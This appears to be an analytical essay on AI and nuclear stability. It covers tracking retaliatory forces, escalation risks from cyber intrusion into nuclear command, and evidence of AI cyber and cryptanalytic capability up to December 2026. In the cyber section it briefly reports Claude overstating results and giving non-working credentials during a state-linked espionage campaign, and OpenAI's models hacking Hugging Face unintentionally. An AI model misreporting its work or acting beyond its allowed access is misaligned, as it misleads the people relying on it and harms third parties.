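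The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Many arrangements of forces could explain the same sensor reports. More data rules some of them out but also makes the calculation take longer, and Geist argues that the work grows faster than computing power can. For example, if sensors detect ten vessels now and ten an hour later, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to match the first set to the second. A third set of ten raises the number of possible histories to (10!)^2, or about 13 trillion. Standard methods can find the best match between two sets without trying every possibility. With three or more sets, the general problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every case efficiently.

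Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University who admires the book, gives two reasons why the task may not be hopeless. The result applies to the worst case, and real situations may be easier. A computer might also find an approximate answer much faster than it could find the best one. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, objects to such arguments in general on similar grounds, saying that someone may solve a particular case by exploiting a regularity in it, or may avoid the problem altogether. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) acknowledges that much of AI consists of practical shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but adds that some problems are intractable even to approximate well.

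Both of Lin's reasons are weaker against a rival that is trying to hide. The defender would try to make the search as hard as it could, though it cannot choose the shape of the ocean or the number of roads. An approximate answer that locates seven of eight submarines is not good enough for a disarming strike.

Winter-Levy thinks these problems are very hard and that AI will remain subject to the laws of physics. But when he mentioned the claim that some of them may be intractable even for extremely advanced AI, he said, "I don't know if I would go that far." His caution seems right, since nobody has shown that finding a particular country's submarines or trucks is intractable. The argument that retaliation will stay secure requires only enough doubt about the result to stop a leader from acting on it, even if the problems can be solved.

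### Whether a leader would act

Lalwani questions whether an attacker could be certain it had found every weapon, because it would also have to be sure that no decoy or false signal had fooled it. Even then, Winter-Levy said, a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

He adds that leaders have a clear idea of what nuclear war would be like, while the consequences of losing an AI race are much less certain. A leader choosing between the two might therefore prefer to lose the race. His main historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s. American leaders did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive strike and did not want to be seen as the aggressor.

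That example shows only that a government once held back, which does not make a vulnerable arsenal secure. A state that could no longer retaliate would depend on its rival's restraint, and the rival could make demands without firing anything, as Pimpale expects. Winter-Levy answers that technological dominance often fails to bring political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. But the United States was fighting over who governed those countries, so those wars are weaker evidence of how a government would act if it faced nuclear destruction and could not retaliate.

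### If destroying 90 per cent is enough

The argument so far rests on the assumption that an attacker needs near-perfect success. Strategists disagree about this, and Winter-Levy described both sides to 80,000 Hours. Most academics who work on the subject think destroying 90 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. In their view, threatening a rival's retaliatory forces is pointless and dangerous. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US government policy, see a very large difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

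The two sides would read the table of eight submarines differently. With a 95 per cent chance of tracking each one, an attacker has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one, which rules out a reliable disarming strike. But it has a 94 per cent chance of missing no more than one. If each submarine carried 80 to 100 warheads, as American ones do on average, and the attacker destroyed every submarine it tracked, it would probably face at most 100 warheads from the sea instead of 640 to 800.

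AI could therefore help an attacker limit damage long before it made a disarming strike possible. Raising the chance of tracking each submarine from 0.5 to 0.9 would still leave the attacker with less than an even chance of finding all eight, but it would cut the average number of survivors from four to 0.8. Approximate answers to the tracking problem would also be more useful for limiting damage than for a disarming strike. Correlated failures would matter more, however, because a plan that usually limited the damage could sometimes fail to limit it at all.

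The reply that a surviving 10 per cent of warheads would still be catastrophic is strongest for large arsenals. On Kristensen and Korda's estimates, a tenth of Russia's deployed warheads is about 180, and a tenth of China's whole stockpile is 62. Even 62 warheads could destroy dozens of cities. If an attack on an arsenal of 50 warheads were equally successful, five would survive, and missile defences might stop some or all of those. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, found this kind of difference persuasive and compared an attack with 300 weapons to one with five.

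No technical study can determine how much damage a government would accept. Pimpale defines success as destroying "almost all" of a rival's forces and avoiding "unacceptable damage", which leaves open how much damage is unacceptable. Winter-Levy calls that a political matter that depends on the stakes and the leader, and doubts that anyone could specify the threshold in advance.

Supporters of damage limitation also argue that American threats to escalate become more credible if a rival believes the United States could greatly limit the damage to itself. The belief can have this effect even if it is wrong. AI could therefore change how much risk each government takes in a crisis, even if both could still retaliate.

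## The case that suspicion of an attack is the greater danger

A government that believes its nuclear weapons are vulnerable may behave differently even if the belief is wrong. Supporters of damage limitation count on this effect when they expect American threats to become more credible. Other analysts worry that a government that suspected AI had given its rival a way to disarm it might prepare to launch on warning, let junior officers fire without orders, or strike first in a crisis.

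James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes this view, although he agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that retaliation is secure. In a preface to *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he denies that the United States could eliminate China's or Russia's ability to retaliate, now or in the foreseeable future, but he thinks a conventional war between the United States and either country could turn nuclear without either side intending it.

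### Why a weapon need not work to be dangerous

An early statement of this position came from three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, described in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). The participants, 15 to 19 per workshop, included nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials, and they discussed what AI might do by 2040. They broadly agreed that it could seriously weaken nuclear stability, but did not agree on how or why.

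At the second workshop, one group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on training programs to produce convincing fakes, thought that the rival could fool any such system. Geist and Lohn reply that the system would only have to look capable to be destabilising. They add that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that already does. A state that expects to lose its deterrent soon has a reason to act while it still can.

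A missile truck, for example, can move while a weapon is in flight, even if the attacker is tracking it well, so in RAND's model an attacker needed three large warheads with a ten-minute flight time to be confident of destroying one truck. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if the attacker fired them from close by. But the truck's owner would probably see those forces gathering near its borders, and might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

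The workshops are evidence of what at most 50 people thought in 2017. They cannot show how likely a war is.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion it might take for a government to strike first. Suppose the government puts its losses at 80 in a war that it starts and at 100 in a war that its rival starts. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival attacks, so firing first looks better only if that chance is above 80 per cent. If the government comes to believe that a rival's first strike would leave it helpless, it might raise the 100 to 160, and the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Signs of an intrusion could also raise its estimate of the chance of attack. Both changes depend on what the government believes and could happen even if the rival's technology did not work.

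Even the lower threshold is high, since the government would have to think an attack as likely as not. But it could do dangerous things short of a full strike. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, thinks a state that feared being disarmed would be more likely to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, to terrify its opponent into backing down. It might instead only issue threats or disperse its missile trucks, which would make later nuclear use more likely.

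### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

A state can develop a missile at home, but it has to prepare most serious cyber attacks inside its rival's networks, often for months or years. Spying requires much the same access. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate, argues that a government that discovers an intruder will often be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. The intruder's purpose can also change. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 began by spying.

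Governments search their networks harder in a crisis, so they are most likely to discover an intrusion, even one that is years old, just when they are deciding whether the other side means to attack. The intruder has no convincing way to reassure them. According to Acton, even proof that the malicious software can only spy would not be enough, because the intruder could insert something worse through the same weakness until the defenders fixed it.

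A government may also suspect an attack without having found any evidence of one. The best cyber attack would stay hidden until someone tried to launch a missile and failed, so finding nothing is not very reassuring. Acton points out that a state with a high opinion of its rival's skill might blame the rival for a breakdown caused by old equipment. Operators who would otherwise take the blame would have a reason to encourage this. A false warning of incoming missiles ends when no missiles arrive, but a suspicion of hidden software could last through a whole crisis.

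AI could worsen this suspicion just by making a rival seem more capable of an attack. A state that had seen AI find weaknesses in ordinary software might assume that AI would soon find them in its nuclear networks too, whether or not the same methods would work there.

There is reasonable evidence that this fear exists. Acton cites two Chinese scholars, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found that Chinese analysts were acutely aware of possible cyber weaknesses in their country's nuclear command. Russian experts disagree. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, described Russia's command systems as isolated and probably safe, while another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

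It is much less certain that fear would lead to the use of force. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* relies on official statements, military writings and how each country organises its cyber forces. American policymakers recognised that a rival could mistake spying for preparation for an attack. Chinese writers recognised how hard it is to tell preparation from an actual cyber attack, but did not discuss the resulting risk of escalation. The study concludes only that the risk "cannot be dismissed".

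### Attacks on systems with two uses

Nuclear and conventional forces share many command systems, so an attack in a conventional war could damage nuclear command by accident. Acton uses the term "entanglement" to describe this overlap together with the growing ability of non-nuclear weapons to threaten the shared systems.

His main example is American early-warning satellites and radars, which detect nuclear missiles but also help defend against conventional ones. China or Russia would therefore have a strong military reason to attack them in a conventional war, and even a limited attack could make it harder for the United States to detect an incoming nuclear strike.

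Acton describes several ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. The victim might fear it was about to lose its nuclear forces and use them first, although the United States does not currently fear being disarmed. It might instead mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. American officials could conclude, for example, that Russia was blinding their missile defences before launching. Finally, American officials might think they were about to lose their last good chance to limit damage by destroying Russian or Chinese weapons. This fear could matter even if such strikes had no real chance of working, because political leaders might not know that.

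Cyber attacks make the problem harder to contain. Planners can usually estimate what a missile might hit besides its target. They know much less about how a rival's networks are connected, and malicious software aimed at a conventional system could spread to a nuclear one.

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) describes a trend mostly towards more risk. Non-nuclear weapons are improving, militaries rely more on shared systems, and the United States has fewer backups than in the Cold War. American, Russian and Chinese plans for conventional war also envisage attacks on such systems. A change in doctrine could reverse part of this trend, since a state that did not plan to attack shared systems would be less likely to frighten its opponent by accident.

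The research company NSI reaches a similar view in *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, and expects threats to shared command systems to be the main source of miscalculation. This too is expert judgement. One recent case suggests that such attacks do not always lead to nuclear use. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

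### A war provoked by someone else

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they called a catalytic war. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) argues that AI could make such a war more plausible. A third party would not need a nuclear weapon to start one if it could interfere with warning systems or spread convincing false information during a crisis.

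In Johnson's main example, from 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The incident shows that a senior official can respond in public to an invented threat, and that a denial can easily end the matter when two countries are not already close to war.

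No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, as Johnson acknowledges. He also thinks an attack on warning systems would be beyond most non-state groups today, though he expects AI to make one easier. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, political scientists who study cyber conflict, point out that a state in a nuclear crisis would have few suspects to consider and would usually identify the intruder correctly. But having so few suspects would also make a third party's deception dangerous, because each rival would be the obvious suspect for the other.

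### An advantage that works only while it is secret

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) worry instead that the victim of an intrusion might suspect too little. They contrast nuclear weapons with cyber operations. A state can show off its missiles without making them much less destructive, and this helps deterrence because both sides can see how much damage a war would do. A cyber operation usually stops working once the target learns enough to repair the weakness, so the attacker cannot use it as a threat. Any threat specific enough not to sound like a bluff would let the target fix the problem.

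Suppose one side has secretly disabled part of the other's nuclear command. In a crisis, the attacker sees no need to back down, because it expects retaliation to fail. The target also stands firm, because it thinks its deterrent is intact and expects the attacker to fear it. If the target knew, it would probably compromise. But the attacker cannot reveal what it has done without losing its advantage, so the two may go to war over a dispute they could have settled.

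Gartzke and Lindsay work out how the result changes with what the target discovers.

| What the target discovers | If its network is intact | If the intruder has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence works as usual | War is more likely, because only the attacker knows that the balance has changed |
| An intrusion that it cannot remove | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire early | The attacker can demand concessions, or the target may fire early |
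| An intrusion that it believes it has removed | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

The middle row connects their argument to the fear of losing weapons before using them. They think a target that discovered how weak it was might fire, but might also give in. They consider a crisis between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous because the strong state is better able to carry out the operation and the weak one is less able to notice it.

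The argument is weakest in assuming that the attacker would be confident. The attacker cannot test the operation against the real network, and a leader who doubted that it would work would have nearly as much reason to back down as before. Secret control over nuclear command would also be very hard to gain, and Lindsay (2019) writes that the difficulty "cannot be overstated". AI would strengthen the argument if it made such operations easier, or if it only made leaders believe that the operations had succeeded. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the added risk of nuclear war as slight, but think it deserves attention because the consequences would be so large.

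### Delegation and launch on warning

Governments that fear a cyber attack on their nuclear command can take precautions long before a crisis to make sure that somebody will still be able to launch nuclear weapons. These precautions may be the most likely effect of AI on nuclear risk, because a government can adopt them without confirming that the threat is real.

One precaution is to give commanders authority to launch if they lose contact with the leadership. This makes an unauthorised launch more likely, and commanders might mistake a local fault for an attack. Acton warns that cyber threats could encourage a state to give this authority to the many junior officers who can order a launch without electronic communications, which would be especially risky. A state might also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, for fear that a hacker could use them to block an authorised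 launch.

A government that trusts neither its officers nor a successor may prefer to rely on a machine. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, explains the Soviet Perimeter system this way in a paper that the Federation of American Scientists published with its 2026 report. He suggests that a leader with the same distrust today might be tempted by an AI trained to imitate his own decisions. China and the United States have both rejected letting AI alone decide to launch.

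Another precaution is launch on warning. Geist and Lohn think that Russia has already moved toward it because its leaders became less confident that their missile trucks could stay hidden from American forces. Russia had once planned to give up large silo-based missiles with several warheads, but it is now investing in a new one, the Sarmat, which it would probably have to launch before an attack arrived. Acton thinks that China may adopt launch on warning only in a crisis. If so, China would rely most on its warning sensors when an opponent had the most reason to attack them.

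Russia's choice is some of the best evidence that a state can change its behaviour out of fear of an ability that has not been proved to exist. That evidence still depends on an interpretation of Russian motives, and Russia had other things to fear, including American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons.

The newest assessments mostly concern the effects of states putting AI into their own nuclear systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 discussion among more than 60 specialists. One panellist argued that slow decisions can be useful in a crisis because they leave time for diplomacy. The summary also warns that if AI could find a state's hidden weapons, that state could be pushed to use them before it lost them. The participants did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or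 more dangerous, and they relied on judgement without presenting new measurements.

AI could also reduce suspicion. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in today's partly automated warning systems. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes software intended to reduce false missile tracks and suggests that AI could recognise faulty sensors, which have caused false alarms before. Better warning would help prevent mistakes about missiles, but it would do less to ease a suspicion that someone had tampered with the warning system itself.

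Nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be the Pentagon's priority. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that these uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on protecting nuclear command from cyber attack continues. This makes the United States less likely to automate nuclear decisions hastily in the near term. It is less reassuring to Russia or China, which fear American intelligence and conventional forces, because the Pentagon is adopting AI quickly in both.

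### Decades of intrusion without war

The most serious objection to this position is that states have broken into each other's networks for decades, and none of these intrusions has led to a nuclear war. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that studies using historical data, surveys and simulations find little connection between cyber attacks and escalation. Researchers suggest that most attacks do too little damage to justify a military response. Because the attacks are secret and bloodless, they may even give leaders a way to avoid something worse. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, also concluded that cyber operations had not escalated conflicts, but warned that a more aggressive American policy could change that.

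Studies have mostly found restraint, and a single exercise that suggests the opposite is weak evidence against them. Gartzke and Lindsay mention one such case, an Israeli exercise in which a regional cyber conflict nearly drew the United States and Russia into a clash.

Those studies are good evidence that an ordinary intrusion rarely leads to war, but weaker evidence about an intrusion into nuclear command during a confrontation between great powers. As of 2020, the United States and China had not had a military crisis with each other since both developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. The surveys and simulations also relied heavily on American participants, who may not react as Chinese or Russian leaders would.

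If governments had discovered such intrusions in ten comparable crises and none had led to war, the true risk of war could still be anywhere from close to zero to 26 per cent per crisis, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. So the record of real crises cannot support a high estimate of the danger, but it includes too few cases to rule out a risk that would be unacceptable with nuclear weapons involved.

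### Remedies, and what governments have agreed

A country can adopt some remedies without a rival's agreement. One is the fail-safe review, a regular, independent examination of how a country's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews, because AI undermines assumptions behind the old ones, such as that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that testing can establish their limits.

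Reviews would help a state understand its own weaknesses, but would do little to reassure its opponent. Acton therefore proposes that states show restraint in operations against nuclear command, and that a senior official be responsible for considering the risk of escalation in war plans and purchases. Gartzke and Lindsay want the president and the defence secretary to understand and approve any such operation. They also recommend varied backups and isolated critical systems, so that a rival has less hope of success.

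A mutual pledge not to intrude on NC3 would address the fear more directly. Acton supports such a norm but expects it to be very hard to define and carry out. Gartzke and Lindsay are more doubtful, because the operations depend on deception and compliance would be hard to check. A pledge would also limit the spying that states do partly to learn whether an attack is coming, and a state that knew less might be more afraid. Even without verification, a pledge could be useful if it led a government to require higher approval for intrusions, but its rival would have no way to see this.

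Governments have made more progress on human control of launch decisions. In November 2024, China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. Kimball supports the principle but writes that states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other to account. The principle also would not help a president interpret an intrusion into a warning network. A person who relies on false information and has only minutes to decide is still formally in control.

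Crisis channels could help with that problem by letting one government ask another about an intrusion before acting on it. In 2020, *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* found that the United States and China had no such channel specifically for cyberspace. The other government might lie, but two rivals could more easily expose a third party's deception if they were talking.

By September 2026, the nuclear-armed states had not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice, according to Kimball, who urged Presidents Trump and Xi to begin them at their summit that month. After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The two leaders met again in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported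 that no written statement released after the talks included this.

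## What AI has been shown to do in cyber attack and defence

A cyber operation has roughly four stages: finding a flaw, using it to get in, staying unnoticed, and causing the intended effect at the right time. On ordinary computer systems, AI has become much better at the first two. There is little public evidence of how well it can do the other two. An attack on launch orders would depend heavily on both, because the intruder might have to wait unnoticed for months and then succeed at one particular moment.

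Most of the detailed public tests date from spring 2026. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the results are a minimum for what the best systems can do now.

### Finding flaws and using them

A software flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, the best models of a year earlier could spot flaws but could not reliably exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to break consistently through the barriers that modern browsers and operating systems put around untrusted code. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack worried them most.

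The CyberGym benchmark measures how often an AI agent can exploit known flaws in real software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a score of 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and 66.6 per cent for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so the failure rate fell by about half.

Anthropic ran those tests on its own product. The best outside check comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It found a larger improvement on simulations of whole attacks.

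The AI Security Institute also estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute does not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. It calls such measures inexact, because models easily complete some tasks that people find hard and fail at others that people do quickly. The two models also score so close to the maximum on some of the tests that those tests can no longer measure how much better a newer model is.

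### Staying hidden and causing an effect

The institute tests whole operations on two simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company's computers, and the other requires a seven-step attack on industrial control equipment. The models work without human help once a test begins. The April version of Mythos Preview completed the company attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version became the first model to complete both attacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the simulations. The institute concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

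These simulations provide little evidence about whether the models can stay hidden, because the networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the April version could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

A success rate of three in ten is far more useful to an attacker with many possible targets than to one with a single target. A criminal who tries 100 similar companies could expect to get into about 30 and would not much care which. An attacker who must get into one particular system has a 30 per cent chance, and a failed attempt may warn the defenders before the next one.

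There is also evidence from real intrusions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude overstated its results and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

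Anthropic noticed this campaign because the attackers were using its service. An intruder who relies on a commercial model risks being detected by the company that runs it, while a state with its own model would not. The case shows that AI can do most of the labour in a spying operation, but it is poor evidence of whether AI helps an intruder hide from the victim.

In the second case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though OpenAI had not intended this. OpenAI later said in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AI can evidently get into a real company's systems without a person directing the attack, but this accident does not show that an attacker could use AI to reliably produce an effect chosen in advance.

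The simulated attack on industrial equipment is the closest public evidence on whether AI can cause a chosen effect on a target system. In that test, the model had a fixed goal and a system to experiment on, but an attacker could not rehearse on a rival's real command network.

### Codes and ciphers

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets the recipient check who sent them. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) explains that cryptography suits AI unusually well because a computer can immediately check whether a proposed key unlocks a message, so a model can try thousands of ideas without waiting for a person to judge each one.

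The first important result came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed method of signing messages designed to resist future quantum computers. The other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that, for the smallest test version, the new attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew their proposal from the American standards process.

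The model needed little expert help. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it worked for 60 hours at an estimated cost of about $100,000, and the main human contribution was telling it not to give up and to look for something worth publishing. *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, a LessWrong post, adds that the person running the experiment had no especially relevant expertise.

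Checking such results can take more expertise than producing them. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES result, however, only speeds up an attack that nobody could run in practice, so experts have to check the argument itself.

Two later results concern RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into its two primes. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle computer chips to factor an 896-bit number in September, the second factoring record in 16 days. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to forge signatures that rely on old 1024-bit keys and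 to factor the keys themselves. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure.

By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, a 1024-bit RSA key takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit one. Adding computers would not make up that difference, so an attacker would need a new mathematical idea. AI has begun to find new ideas in other areas of cryptography, but no laboratory had publicly demonstrated a break of 2048-bit RSA when *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) reviewed the evidence in November.

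### The December 2026 disclosures

On December 2, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. ONCD, NSA and CISA's *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* adds that the discoveries do not present "an immediate and widespread threat". (The agencies are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

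Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that their researchers had separately discovered the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and a software patch cannot remove them. Users have to switch to a different method.

The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are or how much human help the models had. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Security experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change encryption methods quickly.

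A separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", which Reuters could not immediately reconcile with the milder joint statement, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be true if the attacks are too expensive to use widely today but likely to become cheaper.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has already published replacement methods, known as post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings do not affect these standards, which rely on different mathematics. In its December 2 notice, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards.

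That call does not show that any of those networks is exposed. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators to find and remove several older methods but did not say that anyone had broken them, and none had been approved for national security systems. None of the public statements mentions a nuclear system. An attacker targeting launch orders would also need to do more than break a cipher, which might let them read or forge messages but would not stop a genuine message from arriving.

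On November 30, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind three of the five main post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. The NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness now depends more on being able to replace any method quickly than on trusting a particular one. This is difficult for equipment built to last for decades.

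### What AI has done for defenders

The AI abilities that help an attacker find flaws in a system also help its owner find them first. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform. Its engineers and security staff worked with the models on a test copy of the platform, and found and fixed several real problems. A British government cyber centre has published a similar case study. Although these exercises were small and the staff were unusually expert, they involved real systems.

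Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch flaws before attackers had anything similar.

Patching removes flaws one at a time, but formal verification can rule out a whole class of them by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

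Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude found bugs and had to patch them before it could complete the proof.

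The proofs have limits. One shows that certain simple test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake, and no proof about a library protects against a stolen password. A proof also helps only if people have stated the right property to prove. Even so, these proofs are the strongest evidence that AI could give defenders a lasting advantage, because even an attacker with a better model could not find a flaw that a proof has ruled out.

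### Who gains more

Defenders do best if they search their software for flaws before attackers do. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a model can find 80 of them. If the owner uses the model first and fixes all 80, an attacker with the same model will probably find few of the remaining 20, because the model tends to miss the same ones. An attacker with a better model might find ten of them. If the owner does nothing, either attacker could find at least 80.

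Green makes a similar argument about cryptography in a passage that Willison quoted, writing that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new methods anyway. Breaking a method before anyone adopts it, as AI did with HAWK, does no damage. The argument would fail if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

Those who are more worried point to how long fixes take. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare. The letter, described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), says hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure will face many more attacks as AI makes advanced methods cheaper. Cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had given the same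 timescale in June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They too recommended using AI for defence. Many of the companies that signed sell AI or security services, so they have an interest in alarming customers, but the agencies do not.

Both views can be right if defenders lose during the transition but win in the long run. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a system is exposed from the day someone builds an attack from it until its owner installs the fix. The table uses invented times to show what happens if AI cuts the time needed to build the attack from 30 days to two.

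| Time the owner takes to install a fix | Days exposed if an attack takes 30 days to build | Days exposed if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 12 |
| 180 days | 150 | 178 |
| 2 years | 700 | 728 |

The owner who takes two weeks to install a fix used to be safe and no longer is. The two slowest owners are each exposed for 28 more days, but they were already exposed for months or years. Many such owners escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If attackers could once build exploits for five of every 100 published flaws and can now build them for 50, a system that has installed no fixes faces ten times as many usable attacks. AI can write the missing fixes faster, but the owner still needs permission to shut down a power station to install them.

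The switch to new cryptography will be just as uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. President Trump's June 2026 executive order gives US government agencies until 2035, but sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and that equipment bought without the new protections may need costly replacement. Military equipment often stays in service for decades, so slow updates could leave it vulnerable too, though isolation and secrecy may offer some protection.

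### Who has these abilities

AI companies have tried to limit who can use their models' most dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber risk and that it would initially limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). After the December discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research.

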